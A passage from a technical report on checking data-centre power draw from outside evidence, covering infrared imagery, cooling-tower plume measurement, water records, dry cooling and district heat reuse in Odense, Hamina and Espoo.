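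Comparing neighbouring buildings removes much of the weather's effect. Building 326 was less than 1 °C cooler than building 333 in 1991 and 4 °C cooler in 1994, which is the change one would expect from shutting it down. But about 2 °C of the 1994 gap could have come from pixels that mixed the roof with the ground beside it and from the supplier's smoothing of the image. A 5% change in one roof's emissivity (how well it emits infrared compared with a perfect emitter) could have shifted its apparent temperature by another 2 to 3 °C. Bernstein therefore wrote that the images suggested he could detect the shutdown of a single building but didn't prove it.

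He concluded that infrared images could not serve as the only check, even for plants this large. Besides the measurement problems, an operator could change the roof's surface or insulation, place other heat sources nearby, or move heat to another part of the site. He thought the images could still prompt an inspection, help inspectors prepare for a visit, or let them visit less often. For more reliable results, he recommended sharper images, calm and clear weather, and occasional measurements of the roofs' emissivity, which an inspector would have to make on site.

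Zhang and von Hippel used the same two Portsmouth images, which Bernstein supplied, so the two papers amount to one test. They had less success with smaller plants. A 1989 Landsat-5 image of Lanzhou showed no warm roof, and they couldn't tell whether the plant was off or its 60-metre-wide building was too narrow for the image's resolution. Centrifuge plants enrich uranium with about a tenth of the electricity, and 1992 images of sites in the Netherlands and Germany showed no convincing signal.

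A data centre's roof should reveal less about power use than Portsmouth's, even in perfect images. Bernstein's equation implies that Portsmouth's roof conducted about 210 watts per square metre on a cold day, or 8% of the roughly 2,600 watts per square metre that the plant used. The rest left mainly through the towers and roof vents. A data hall is also much cooler inside than Portsmouth was. If the air under the ceiling were 30 °C, the same roof would be about 7 °C warmer than the outdoor air on a 4 °C day, and no warmer on a 30 °C day. Operators try to hold the hall at a fixed temperature whatever the servers are doing, so the load could double without warming the roof. The cooling equipment is a better guide to power use.

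### From a tower's exhaust temperature to its heat

Savannah River National Laboratory, a US government laboratory in South Carolina, has worked on this for decades. One of its methods starts from the temperature of the air leaving a tower. Aleman and Garrett (2015), in *Operational Cooling Tower Model (CTTool v1.0)*, describe a computer program that converts this temperature into heat output in four steps:

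1. Measure the apparent temperature of the tower's mouth in an infrared image, then correct it for the fan blades, the sky and the vapour in between. The correction comes from 32,400 simulated combinations of conditions.
2. Guess the temperature of the hot water entering the tower. From that, the weather, and the flows of air and water, calculate how warm the exhaust air would be.
3. Adjust the guess until the calculated exhaust temperature matches the corrected measurement.
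4. Calculate the heat from the energy that the water lost or the air gained.

The image gives only the exhaust temperature, so the observer must know or estimate the flows of air and water. An error in either flow can matter more than an error in the image. In the earlier example of a cooling tower, where each kilogram of air gained 45 kilojoules, a 1 °C error in the exhaust temperature changes the calculated heat by about 10% on a mild day and 15% on a hot, humid one. But if the operator runs the fans at half speed, each kilogram of air carries away twice as much energy, and an observer who assumed full speed would calculate 200 MW at a 100 MW site.

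Aleman and Garrett checked the program against instruments on towers at the Savannah River nuclear site. The results below show how much the tower cooled the water. If the water flow is known, a percentage error in this cooling causes the same percentage error in the heat estimate.

| Tower and fan setting | Measured average | Calculated average | Typical error of one reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-Area, fan on | 3.18 °C | 3.17 °C | 0.60 °C (19%) |
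| H-Area, fan on | 3.55 °C | 2.99 °C | 0.77 °C (22%) |
| F-Area, fan off | 0.81 °C | 0.73 °C | 0.53 °C (65%) |
| H-Area, fan off | 1.31 °C | 1.30 °C | 0.69 °C (53%) |

Three of the four averages are within about 10% of the measured value, but single readings are much less accurate. These tests used ground measurements, so an outside observer working from images would also have errors from the images.

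The fans-off rows matter because water keeps circulating and giving up some heat after the fans stop. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency funded measurements with the fans off because towers at suspected weapons sites often ran that way for long periods, at a small fraction of their design load. A data centre with more tower cells than it needs may also run with its fans off in winter.

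The viewing angle also limits the method. When a sensor looks from more than about 45 degrees off vertical, the rim of a typical tower hides the mouth, and the sensor sees only the rim and the deck around it. Aleman and Garrett warn that a heat estimate from those surfaces alone is much less certain.

### From the size of the cloud to heat

The laboratory's other method uses visual images instead of an infrared camera. In *Assessment of Mechanical Draft Cooling Tower Thermal Emissions from Visual Images*, Sobecki, Garrett and colleagues (2023) measured the volume of the cloud above a 12-fan tower at a gas-fired power station in the south-eastern United States. The tower rejects 400 to 700 MW of heat, about as much as a very large data centre.

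Eight cameras stood on the ground around the tower. A neural network outlined the cloud in each picture, and a program divided the air above the tower into small cubes and removed every cube that any camera showed to be clear. Counting the remaining cubes gave the cloud's volume. The method produced 289 volumes, from about 6,000 to 1.45 million cubic metres.

The team then simulated the cloud with a physical model that included the outdoor air the cloud draws in as it rises. They raised the exhaust temperature in the model until the simulated cloud was as large as the real one, then calculated the heat output from that temperature, the airflow and the weather.

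Averaged over all the pictures, the method gave 343 MW using weather data from 11 airports, compared with a measured 378 MW. Sobecki and colleagues put the error of the average at 6 to 12%, depending on the weather data. Estimates from single pictures were far less reliable. Their average error was 103 MW, or 27% of the average output, and the worst was wrong by 118%.

Much of this uncertainty comes from the weather data. The size of the cloud depends heavily on the gap between the air temperature and the dew point, the temperature at which vapour starts to condense. An error of 1 °C in the average gap changed the calculated heat by 17%. The method's estimate was 98% of the true average heat with data from six urban or military airfields, but only 79% with data from five rural ones. The team couldn't explain the difference. They could tell which airfields worked best because they knew the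 true output, which someone checking a disputed declaration wouldn't know.

They also calculated that averaging 50 randomly chosen pictures would reduce the error to 4.5%. But averaging can't remove a constant error, such as the one caused by using weather readings from an airfield whose air is always a little drier than the air at the tower. The 4.5% figure therefore understates the error at a new site.

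Still, a method that could come within about 10% of average heat would be more accurate than counting fans, which can be off by a factor of 1.4. It would also show which fans were running, since a cell with its fan off makes a much smaller cloud. The cameras would have to surround the tower, though, at a distance that the site's neighbours might not allow. Sobecki and colleagues suggest that commercial satellite images could eventually replace the cameras.

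### What the neural network added

Sobecki, Deschaine and d'Entremont (2024), in *Multi-Modal Machine Learning to Predict the Energy Discharge Levels*, tried to correct the errors in heat estimates made from single pictures. They first adjusted the two numbers that control how fast the cloud draws in outdoor air. After 867,000 simulations, the average error was still 28%, so those numbers weren't the main source of error.

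They then trained a small neural network on two-thirds of the same 289 cases and tested it on the rest. The network had an R² of 0.986, meaning its estimates explained 98.6% of the variation in the real heat output. The physical model's R² was 0.36. In a stricter test, in which they split the data into five parts and tested on each in turn, the network's R² was 0.969.

That improvement probably overstates what an outside observer could achieve. Besides the cloud's volume and the weather, the network received the temperature of the exhaust air and a list of which fans were on, both from the power station. The station's data and the weather are most of what an engineer needs to calculate the heat without a picture. The paper doesn't show how well the network performs without the volume, or without the station's data, so the volume may have contributed little.

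The network also learned from the station's own record of its heat output, so false records from the operator would produce false estimates. Checking power against a declared WUE has the same problem. Sobecki and colleagues didn't test the network at another tower, and they say that someone would need to before using it elsewhere. A checker could supply reliable training data by measuring heat in the cooling pipes for a few weeks, then use the cameras to extend the inspection between visits, much as Bernstein proposed for satellite images.

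### Satellite tests at five nuclear plants

The US Department of Energy tested satellite measurements of waste heat more directly with a demonstration satellite, the Multispectral Thermal Imager, whose infrared pixels were 20 metres wide. Garrett's *Monitoring Waste Heat Rejection to the Environment via Remote Sensing* describes how the Savannah River laboratory took measurements on the ground at five nuclear power plants while the satellite photographed them. Pilgrim discharged its cooling water into the ocean, Comanche Peak and H. B. Robinson used lakes, Turkey Point used canals, and Vogtle, in Georgia, used tall cooling towers.

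After about two years, the team had 10 to 33 clear images. They calibrated the images with the ground measurements and compared the resulting temperature maps with simulations of the water's movement. At Pilgrim, the simulation reproduced how the wind carried the warm water straight out to sea on one occasion and along the shore past the plant's water intake on another. Garrett reports no error for heat output at any of the plants, so the tests show that satellites can map waste heat well but don't show that they can measure a plant's power. Even the maps depended on instruments that the plants had let the team install.

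At Vogtle, the team measured the temperature and humidity of the air inside a tower. Towers of this type have no fans, so the warm air rises by itself, at a speed that depends on how much warmer it is than the air outside. Zhang and von Hippel calculate that in a 60-metre tower on a 20 °C day with 50% humidity, air that leaves 14.5 °C warmer than it entered rises at about 4 metres a second and carries away about 0.3 MW through each square metre of the tower's mouth. An observer could therefore estimate the airflow from the temperature, without knowing a fan's speed, though a 1 °C error would change the heat estimate by about 11%. Data centres generally use towers with fans, so a good result at Vogtle wouldn't show that the method works on them.

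Savannah River also found a way to estimate the heat leaving a lake from thermal images. *Direct measurement of heat flux from cooling lake thermal imagery* (Garrett, Villa-Aleman and colleagues, 2007) reports laboratory experiments in which the unevenness of the water's surface temperature rose linearly with heat loss between 400 and 1,800 watts per square metre. *Measurement of Wind Speed from Cooling Lake Thermal Imagery* reports that another statistic of the temperature pattern tracked the wind speed over a lake, which removes the need for a separate wind instrument. But a lake also absorbs sunlight and stores heat for days, so the heat leaving its surface at one moment isn't the same as the heat a plant is putting into it.

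### What spoils a reading

Clouds block both infrared and ordinary satellite images. Bernstein found about 200 Landsat images of Portsmouth taken over ten years. After he removed the cloudy ones, those with corrupted data and those he couldn't preview, 50 were left, or five a year. He considered five to ten a year enough for an enrichment plant, where a major change takes months. A data centre can change its load within minutes, and Landsat pass times are public, so an operator could schedule lighter work for those hours.

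Sunshine warms roofs and tower decks, so infrared images are easiest to interpret at night or early in the morning. Humidity is often highest then too, which makes the visible cloud larger and easier to measure. But a thick cloud spoils the infrared reading of exhaust temperature, because its droplets emit infrared themselves and the sensor measures the cloud instead of the tower's mouth.

Reflective surfaces cause two problems. A white roof absorbs less sunlight and stays cooler during the day, though it may emit infrared as well as a dark one. A bare metal roof emits much less infrared and reflects the cold sky, so it looks colder than it is. Near 27 °C, according to Zhang and von Hippel, a 1.3% difference in emissivity looks like a 1 °C difference in temperature. Comparing a calm day with a windy one can help distinguish differences in temperature from differences in emissivity, because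 wind cools a warm roof but doesn't change its emissivity.

### Infrared images of data centres

Sharper images would solve some of these problems, but infrared wavelengths are about 20 times longer than visible ones, so a satellite that shows one-metre details in visible light would show only about 20-metre details in infrared with the same optics. A sensor can still detect an object smaller than one pixel if the object's area, multiplied by how much warmer it is than its surroundings, is large enough. The 14 fans on the cooling towers at Google's Omaha building have a combined area of about 333 square metres. If their exhaust were 15 °C warmer than the ground and they all fell within one pixel, the signal would be about 5,000 square-metre-degrees. Landsat-5 would need 7,000 to 14,000 to detect it, according to Zhang and von Hippel's figures, and Landsat-7, with 60-metre pixels, would need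 2,000 to 4,000. Landsat-7 could probably have shown that the towers were on, but not how much heat they were rejecting.

Commercial satellites can take sharper thermal images. HotSat-1, which the British company SatVu launched in 2023, used shorter infrared wavelengths to reach a resolution of 3.5 metres, but it failed within about six months. Even at that resolution, a fan 5.5 metres across is only about one and a half pixels wide, so most readings would mix the exhaust with the rim. Drones and aircraft can get close enough to measure each fan separately, where they can legally fly.

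Identifying cooling equipment from thermal images, as Epoch AI does, is much easier than measuring how much heat it gives off. The Savannah River errors come from power stations and the laboratory's own towers, and they can't be applied directly to a data centre, where the fans may change speed with the weather and the load. To use an image as evidence against a declared power figure, a checker would need to run the same kind of test at a data centre, comparing infrared readings with metered power.

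On-site gas turbines also make the measurement harder, because their exhaust can carry more energy as heat than they deliver as electricity. The observer has to measure the stacks' heat separately from the cooling plant's.

Gas turbines are easy to find in infrared images because their exhaust is hundreds of degrees hotter than a cooling tower's. In 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center, a US legal group, published infrared images taken from the air over xAI's first data centre in Memphis. The city's mayor had said that 15 of the site's 35 gas turbines were running, but the images showed heat coming from 33. That was strong evidence against the mayor's count, but the images couldn't show how much electricity the turbines were producing, because a turbine's stack is hot even at part load.

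## What is left of the check when a site is cooled without water?

When a site gives off all its heat to dry air, there is no evaporation to measure and no cloud above a tower for a camera to record. But at liquid-cooled sites the heat still travels through a pipe before it reaches the fans, and a checker can measure it there.

### How heat leaves without evaporation

A dry cooler is just a radiator with a fan, so it can't bring coolant below the outdoor air temperature. An air-cooled chiller can supply cold water even on a hot day because its compressor makes the refrigerant much hotter than the air outside.

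According to Nvidia's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, coolant that enters the company's Rubin servers at 45 °C, the highest temperature they accept, leaves at about 55 °C. On a 35 °C day, a dry cooler alone can cool it back to 45 °C, whereas a hall that needed water at 20 °C would have to run chillers or evaporate water.

Some sites use pumped refrigerant, which Nvidia describes as liquid refrigerant that moves heat to outdoor heat exchangers without large compressors inside the facility. The refrigerant absorbs heat mostly by boiling, with little change in temperature, so a checker can't calculate the heat by multiplying flow by temperature difference.

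### A closed loop can still end in a wet cooler

Operators often describe new sites as having a closed loop. They fill the loop once, and the same water then recirculates. The loop would take the same amount of water whether the servers later drew 5 MW or 100 MW, so the initial water delivery proves only that the loop exists. Later top-ups replace water lost to leaks or drained for repairs.

A site with a closed cooling loop may still evaporate water outdoors. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of US data centres and public water supplies, describes a 1 GW data centre under construction in Lebanon, Indiana. Its operator advertises a closed loop that recirculates the same water, but has secured up to 8 million US gallons (about 30,300 cubic metres) a day for evaporative cooling in the hottest weather. At four cycles of concentration and a latent share of 0.8,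 that would be enough makeup water for towers rejecting 800 MW.

The operator expects to use no water for most of the year. A checker would see no water use on the January bill, but in July might find that the site is one of the largest water users in the county.

Equipment names can also suggest evaporation where there is none. A "water-cooled chiller" normally sends its heat to a cooling tower. Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* (2025) describes a very large water-cooled chiller plant at Fairwater, its Wisconsin site, but the hot water goes to coils cooled by 172 fans, each 20 feet (6.1 metres) across, and none of it evaporates.

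### How far new sites have moved

Microsoft's *Sustainable by design* (2024) describes a cooling design that evaporates no water, which the company adopted for all its new data-centre designs from August 2024. It planned pilots in Phoenix and Wisconsin for 2026 and expected the new sites to start opening in late 2027. The Fairwater site in Wisconsin is close to this design but still uses some water. A closed loop cools more than 90% of its capacity, and outdoor air cools the remaining servers, with water added on the hottest days. Han and colleagues cite an estimate that the site needs water for at most 480 hours a year. Its planned peak water use is 0.7 million gallons a day, about 30 times the daily average.

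Nvidia is pushing its customers the same way. On 22 June, it announced that its newest servers use liquid cooling throughout (Fortune, 2026). Ali Heydari, who directs Nvidia's data-centre cooling, claims that its reference design consumes no water, and that operators in some climates might need chillers for perhaps 1% of the year. Nvidia says a conventional tower system uses 2.6 million gallons of water per megawatt per year, or about 27 cubic metres per megawatt per day, while the new design uses almost none in favourable climates. These claims apply to a recommended design, and a customer can still connect Rubin servers to any plant that supplies suitable coolant, including a cooling tower.

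Many existing sites still evaporate water at least some of the time. In *Inside Microsoft's two-decade push to cut water intensity while scaling for growth*, company executives Priest and Solomon class about 90% of Microsoft's 2025 fleet as "low- to zero-water". That group includes sites that cool the halls with outdoor air and evaporate water when the air is above 29.4 °C. The table gives the executives' range of yearly water use for each type of site.

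| Cooling system | Million litres per site per year | What the water record reveals about heat |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling towers | 750 to 1,150 | Heat all year, after the usual corrections |
| Hybrid fluid coolers | 350 to 425 | Heat while the coolers run wet |
| Direct outdoor air | 0 to 300 | Mostly weather and airflow |
| Air-cooled chillers and liquid-cooled AI sites | 0 | Nothing |

Other operators are further behind in moving away from water. Han and colleagues compiled 2024 figures for twelve large companies, and all of them used some water, from 0.06 to 1.36 litres per kilowatt-hour of IT energy. One of the biggest had only four air-cooled sites among its 23 in the US. These figures don't show how much of the whole industry uses wet or dry cooling. Still, water will remain useful evidence at many sites. In Han and colleagues' middle growth case, US data centres withdraw 166 million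 gallons a day in 2030, up from 74 million in 2024, even if water use per kilowatt-hour falls by 10% a year.

Some operators have no choice but to cool without water, so a dry design isn't a sign of concealment. In Newton County, Georgia, a data-centre project asked for about 6 million gallons a day, more than the county's existing infrastructure could supply. A checker can often find out in advance whether a site will use water for cooling. For example, the City of San José publishes a list of data-centre planning applications, and one entry gives a maximum power of 99 MW and air cooling. Water records for that site wouldn't help a checker estimate its power.

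### Measuring the heat in the air

At a dry site all the heat ends up in moving air, and the formula is the same as for water. A kilogram of air takes up about 1.006 kilojoules for each kelvin, a quarter as much as water. If the air warms by 12 K, carrying away 100 MW takes

*100,000 kW ÷ (1.006 × 12) ≈ 8,300 kg of air a second*

At a density of 1.15 kg per cubic metre, the airflow is about 7,200 cubic metres a second. The water loop in the earlier example carried the same heat at a flow of 2.4 cubic metres a second.

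The water flows through a few pipes, while the air leaves through every fan on the site. A plant of 60 air-cooled chillers with 24 fans each has 1,440 outlets. Fairwater has 172 much larger fans. CRN's *Microsoft Unveils ‘World’s Most Powerful AI Datacenter,’ President Brad Smith Says* reports county filings that list data halls of 194.4 and 43.2 MW. If nine-tenths of that load goes through the fans, each one rejects about 1.2 MW, before counting any heat from the chillers' compressors. With a 12 K rise, the air would leave at roughly 3 metres a second, no faster than a light breeze, so wind blowing across the plant could easily disturb a reading.

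Even without wind, air speed varies across the face of a fan, and temperature varies across the coil because the coolant is hotter where it enters than where it leaves, so a checker has to average readings from many points. An error of 1 K in the temperature rise changes the calculated heat by 8%. If the airflow is also uncertain by 5%, the combined error is nearly 10%, or nearly 10 MW at a 100 MW site. The 1 K and 5% errors are assumptions, though not pessimistic ones. A heat meter on the loop would be about seven times more accurate.

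Some errors affect every fan in the same way, so sampling more fans doesn't reduce them. For example, exhaust air often drifts back into the intakes. Suppose the weather station reads 25 °C, but the air enters the coils at 27 °C and leaves at 39 °C. The true rise is 12 K, but a checker who used the weather station's reading would calculate 14 K and overstate the heat by 17%. Thermometers at the intakes would prevent this error.

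Air density also matters, because a fan at a given speed moves a nearly constant volume of air, and that volume weighs about 10% less at 35 °C than at 5 °C.

### What fan power and fan speed add

Modern fans usually have electronic speed controls that can log how fast they run. Airflow rises in proportion to speed, and fan power rises roughly with its cube, so a fan at 80% speed moves 80% of the air on about 51% of the power. A checker who calculates airflow from fan power therefore gets an error of only about 3% in the flow from a 10% error in the power reading. The fans use little electricity. Pushing 7,200 cubic metres a second through coils that need a pressure of 150 pascals, at 60% efficiency, takes 1.8 MW.

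Airflow alone isn't enough to calculate the heat rejected, though, because a dry cooler's output also depends on the gap between the returning coolant and the outdoor air. If the coolant returns at 50 °C and the air is at 20 °C, the gap is 30 K. Rejecting 10% more heat would require at least 10% more air, which takes a third more fan power. A day about 3 °C warmer would raise fan power by about as much with no change in load. At 30 °C the gap shrinks to 20 K, and the fans need 3.4 times as much power as at 20 °C to reject the same heat.

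The operator could also leave the fans alone and let the coolant run about 3 °C warmer. A checker therefore needs the coolant temperature as well as the weather and the fan logs. The checker must also know that the coils are clean, because dirt reduces the airflow.

If the coolant temperatures are known, only a flow meter is needed to calculate the heat directly. Fan logs are most useful as a second record. An operator who altered the loop's heat meter to read 10% low would also have to alter the fan logs, hour by hour, to match the false reading and the weather.

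### The liquid loop still works as a meter

The flow-and-temperature method works the same way with dry heat rejection. Nvidia's coolant warms by 10 K, from 45 to 55 °C, as in the earlier worked example, so the same 1.4% error applies. The calculation needs a correction for the liquid, because Nvidia's coolant is a quarter propylene glycol and carries roughly 3% less heat per litre than pure water. The outdoor part of the loop may contain a different mixture, especially where winters are cold.

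The meter's location depends on the cooling equipment. At a site with dry coolers, it goes on the pipes that lead to them. An air-cooled chiller has no water on its outdoor side, so the checker has to meter the water circulating inside the building and add the compressors' electricity use, measured separately.

New AI halls should be easier to check this way than older ones. Han and colleagues note that at least 20% of the heat from liquid-cooled AI racks usually goes into the room air. But Rubin servers have no fans, so nearly all of their heat enters the liquid. Storage and ordinary servers elsewhere in the building may still need air cooling, as they do at Fairwater.

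The check is hard to do in an older type of hall that is cooled directly with outdoor air. Microsoft made this its main cooling method as early as 2008, according to Priest and Solomon. Such a building has no water loop to meter and uses no water on most days, so an inspector would have to measure the air to check its power draw from the heat it gives off.

### Hybrid plants and the lower bound

Many sites reject some of their heat through wet equipment and some through dry equipment, and the water record covers only the wet part. If a checker knows that a site's towers rejected 60 MW, the site as a whole rejected at least that much, but the water record can't show how much heat the dry equipment rejected.

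An operator can use this gap to hide undeclared servers. Suppose a site declares 100 MW, with 60 MW going to cooling towers and 40 MW to dry coolers, and then switches on 10 MW of undeclared servers connected to the towers. The towers' load would rise to 70 MW and their makeup water use by 380 cubic metres a day. If the operator opens a valve and sends warm water carrying 10 MW of heat from another hall to the dry coolers instead, makeup water use returns to its old value.

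| | As declared | Hidden servers, no switch | Hidden servers, 10 MW switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat to towers | 60 MW | 70 MW | 60 MW |
| Heat to dry coolers | 40 MW | 40 MW | 50 MW |
| Total heat | 100 MW | 110 MW | 110 MW |
| Makeup at four cycles | 2,270 m³ a day | 2,650 m³ a day | 2,270 m³ a day |

The first and last columns have identical water records. Conductivity readings and weather corrections wouldn't tell them apart, because the towers reject the same amount of heat in both. The difference is in the dry coolers, whose fans must move at least 25% more air and use about twice the power, roughly 1.4 MW instead of 0.7 MW on the earlier assumptions. If the towers and dry coolers share a loop, a heat meter upstream of where the pipes divide would read 110 MW in both of the last two columns.

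Without that meter, the checker can still set upper and lower limits on the total. If the dry coolers could reject at most 80 MW on the day, the site's heat was between 60 and 140 MW. The checker could then rule out a declaration of 50 MW, but not one of 100 or 110 MW.

In practice, the lower bound that water use sets on power can be very low. Han and colleagues report that data centres in Loudoun Water's service area, in northern Virginia, withdrew 10.9 million gallons on their peak day in 2024. Evaporating all of it would have absorbed about 1,160 MW of heat. They estimate the area's IT load at roughly 4,013 MW, so water could account for at most 29% of the servers' heat that day. They derived the load from a regional study's figure for water use per megawatt. A lower figure elsewhere in the regional study would put the load near 4,480 MW and the share at 26%.

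The bound can also fail entirely at sites with evaporative air coolers, where the water removes heat from the outside air instead of from the servers. The 100 MW hall from the earlier example, with its air limited to 25 °C, would evaporate about 185 cubic metres of water an hour on a dry 40 °C day. That absorbs 125 MW of heat, more than the servers produce. A checker who treated this figure as the minimum power draw would accuse an honest operator of hiding 25 MW.

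Control settings can also change how much water a site uses per kilowatt-hour. Priest and Solomon report that better control of temperature and humidity cut this ratio by 23% in a single year at Microsoft's Phoenix sites. Using the previous year's ratio would have made the estimate of the servers' power 23% too low.

### The electricity bill on hot days

Dry cooling generally uses more electricity, especially in summer. Han and colleagues compared two Nevada sites belonging to one company and found that the mostly dry site had an annual PUE 6.4 to 10.2% higher than the one that relied on evaporation. Microsoft acknowledges that giving up evaporation raises PUE, but expects only a "nominal" rise in yearly energy use because its newer chips tolerate warmer water and its chillers can work less.

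Estimates for peak conditions are larger and less clear. Han and colleagues cite company claims that data centres with water cooling use 25 to 35% less electricity than air-cooled ones. A saving that large is hard to believe for a whole modern site. At a PUE of 1.4, all the overhead is 29% of facility power, so even removing all of it wouldn't save 35%. The figure makes more sense as a saving in the cooling system's own electricity, and elsewhere Han and colleagues describe a saving of 10 to 35% for the coolers. Their reference case assumes that evaporation lowers peak PUE by 0.15, which is 15 MW for servers drawing 100 MW.

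Whether the extra electricity used for dry cooling helps a checker depends on how the site is metered. Suppose a dry site's servers draw 100 MW, and its PUE rises from 1.2 on a mild day to 1.35 on a hot one. Its facility power should rise from 120 to 135 MW, so an operator who reported a flat 120 MW through a heatwave would have to explain why it hadn't risen. But 135 MW could equally mean that the servers were drawing 112.5 MW at a PUE of 1.2, so an operator could pass off extra server power as cooling. SemiAnalysis attributes 60 to 80% of the electricity that doesn't reach the IT equipment to cooling, mainly to chillers, so a separate meter on the chillers would largely distinguish the two cases.

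The chillers' electricity meter can also give a rough measure of heat. If the manufacturer's data give a coefficient of performance of 4 at 35 °C, and the compressors draw 25 MW, the chillers are removing about 100 MW of heat from the building. Dirty coils would lower the coefficient and make the checker overestimate the heat. On cool days, when the compressors stop, the method gives no reading.

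Hot weather also makes the valve trick harder. Dry coolers that could take an extra 10 MW at 10 °C may be unable to at 38 °C. The operator then has to switch the hidden servers off, send their heat to the towers, where the makeup meter would register the extra water, or run chillers, which would add to the electricity bill. A checker with only a few days of access to a hybrid site should choose the hottest days.

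## What changes when the waste heat is sold or reused?

A dry cooler still puts a site's heat into the air beside the building, but an operator who sells the heat sends it through a buried pipe to radiators across town. Anyone estimating power from outside the fence will miss that heat. For an inspector, though, it may be the best-recorded heat on the site, because a buyer who pays for it will want it metered.

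### How the heat gets to a customer

Large buyers are usually district heating networks, which carry hot water through insulated pipes from central plants to homes and offices. Data-centre heat is normally too cool for these networks. UNEP Copenhagen Climate Centre's *Fjernvarme Fyn utilization of surplus heat from data centers*, which describes a scheme in Odense, Denmark, gives a maximum of about 50 °C for such heat, while the network in Hamina, Finland, receives water at over 85 °C.

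A heat pump raises the waste heat to the delivery temperature. It works like a chiller, but the useful output is the warm water instead of the cold. The bigger the temperature rise, the more electricity it needs. Its coefficient of performance, the heat delivered divided by the electricity used, can't exceed the delivery temperature in kelvin (358 K for 85 °C) divided by the rise. That limit is 6 for a rise from 25 to 85 °C and about 10 for a rise from 50 to 85 °C. Large machines typically reach around half the limit, so coefficients between 3 and 5 are plausible.

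Some buyers, such as greenhouses and fish farms, can use water at 35 °C, which a heat exchanger can supply without a heat pump. A factory that needs steam is a poor match for any data centre, because the waste heat would have to be raised to a much higher temperature.

### The heat-pump balance

The heat pump adds its own electricity to the heat it moves:

*heat delivered = server heat + compressor electricity*

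*server heat = heat delivered × (1 − 1/coefficient of performance)*

Suppose a heat pump with a coefficient of performance of 4 takes 20 MW of heat from the servers. Its compressor draws 6.7 MW, and the customer receives 26.7 MW of heat. A checker who relies on the customer's meter will therefore overestimate the servers' heat by a third unless they subtract the pump's electricity.

That mistake could lead to a false accusation. If a 100 MW site sends 20 MW to the buyer and 80 MW to its cooling towers, a checker who added the buyer's reading to the towers' heat would get 106.7 MW. The extra 6.7 MW would look like an undeclared power supply, although the pump drew it through the buyer's own electricity connection. If the pump ran on the site's supply instead, the site's electricity meter would match the heat total of 106.7 MW.

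Assuming a coefficient of performance is a poor substitute for measuring the heat pump's electricity use. With 26.7 MW at the buyer's meter, a coefficient of 3 implies 17.8 MW of server heat and a coefficient of 5 implies 21.3 MW. The coefficient also changes through the year, since many networks send out hotter water in cold weather. A chiller's coefficient counts the heat removed, while a heat pump's counts the heat delivered. A checker who confused the two would expect 25 MW at the buyer's meter instead of 26.7 MW.

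A meter on the pipes between the data centre and the heat pump avoids all of these problems. It measures server heat directly, from flow and temperature, as accurately as it would on any other cooling loop.

### Schemes in Odense, Hamina and Espoo

In Odense, Meta blows hot air from its servers over water coils, and the warmed water goes to a heat pump station. The local heating company, Fjernvarme Fyn, paid for the station and operates it, according to Alfa Laval's *Waste heat from Odense data center to warm local community*. A loop of cooling water circulates between the two sites. The first phase had nine heat pumps with a capacity of 24 MW.

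Published figures for the heat recovered each year differ by more than a factor of two. Mission Critical's *Denmark data center to warm local community* gives 100,000 MWh, based on an early plan. UNEP Copenhagen Climate Centre's *District Heating in Denmark, the case of Fjernvarme Fyn* gives 160,000 MWh. *Largest Danish heat pump installation utilizing surplus heat from data center*, by the engineering company Ramboll, gives 215,000 MWh. Nine pumps running at full capacity all year would deliver only 210,000 MWh, so the largest figure must assume a bigger plant.

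Heat pumps could also explain the gap between the last two figures. With a coefficient of performance of 3.9, they would turn 160,000 MWh of server heat into 215,000 MWh at the customer. Both organisations describe their figure as surplus heat from the data centre, so the match may be a coincidence. But a checker who used either number without knowing whether it was measured before or after the heat pumps could be wrong about the servers' heat by a third.

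Google's data centre in Hamina is cooled with seawater, according to ESG Today's *Google to Recover Heat from Data Center*, so it had no cooling tower whose water use could fall when the heat was reused. The Asia Business Daily's *Ⅱ. Finland’s Eco-Friendly Data Center, a Partner in Urban Transformation* reports that the town's energy company has run a 7.5 MW heat pump plant nearby since November 2025. Water from the data centre gives up its heat there, then returns as cooling water.

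The data centre now supplies 80% of the heat that Hamina's network needs. A checker can't work out from this figure how much of the site's heat is reused, because it is a share of a small town's demand. If the heat pump plant's output is 7.5 MW and its coefficient of performance is 4, it takes at most 5.6 MW from the servers. At a site drawing 100 MW, the other 94 MW would still go into the sea.

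The largest of the three schemes opened without any server heat. Fortum (2026), a Finnish energy company, announced in May that it had started two heat plants beside Microsoft data-centre sites in Espoo and Kirkkonummi, near Helsinki. For now they run on outdoor air and electric boilers, and Microsoft's heat will arrive in phases from 2027. The plants' 72 water-to-water heat pumps can deliver up to 180 MW. The plants also have 200 MW of boilers and a store that holds 800 MWh. Fortum expects the data centres eventually to cover about 40% of the area's yearly heat demand of 2 terawatt-hours.

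Heating demand is very low in summer, so some of the heat will always go to waste. In *Data centres Helsinki region*, Fortum says it expects customers to use about 75% of the data centres' heat over a year. Forty per cent of the demand is 800 gigawatt-hours. If all of that is server heat, and if it is 75% of the total, the data centres will give off about 1,070 gigawatt-hours a year, which puts their average power at roughly 122 MW. If the 800 gigawatt-hours include the heat pumps' electricity at a coefficient of 4, the average falls to 91 MW. Metered figures would narrow that range only if the checker knew where the meter was.

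### What an outside observer loses

The next table shows an invented site through the year. Its servers and chillers always put 100 MW of heat into the cooling loop, and its towers run at four cycles of concentration. The weather conditions are those of the freezing day and the hot, humid day in the earlier cooling-tower example.

| | January | July |
|---|---|---|
| Heat to the buyer's heat pump | 60 MW | 5 MW |
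| Heat to the cooling towers | 40 MW | 95 MW |
| Makeup water | 1,060 m³ a day | 3,930 m³ a day |
| Buyer's meter, at a coefficient of 4 | 80 MW | 6.7 MW |

Makeup water nearly quadruples while the load stays the same. A checker who corrected perfectly for weather and conductivity but didn't know about the heat sale would conclude in January that the site drew 40 MW. The towers' vapor plumes would also be smaller that month, and some of the fans would be off.

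Selling heat affects estimates based on cooling equipment differently. The buyer takes little heat in July, so the operator still needs enough coolers for the whole site, and the equipment count stays as high as before. In January, however, the buyer can take heat beyond what the coolers can reject, so the site can draw more power than the count suggests. A site with 100 MW of coolers could run at 160 MW all winter if the heat network took the other 60 MW.

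The heat buyer's equipment can also lead an analyst to overestimate the data centre's cooling capacity. Fortum's two plants include 40 air-to-water heat pumps, which draw heat from the outdoor air and might look like dry coolers from above. An infrared image could help distinguish them, because the heat pumps' exhaust is colder than the surrounding air.

### The buyer as an independent witness

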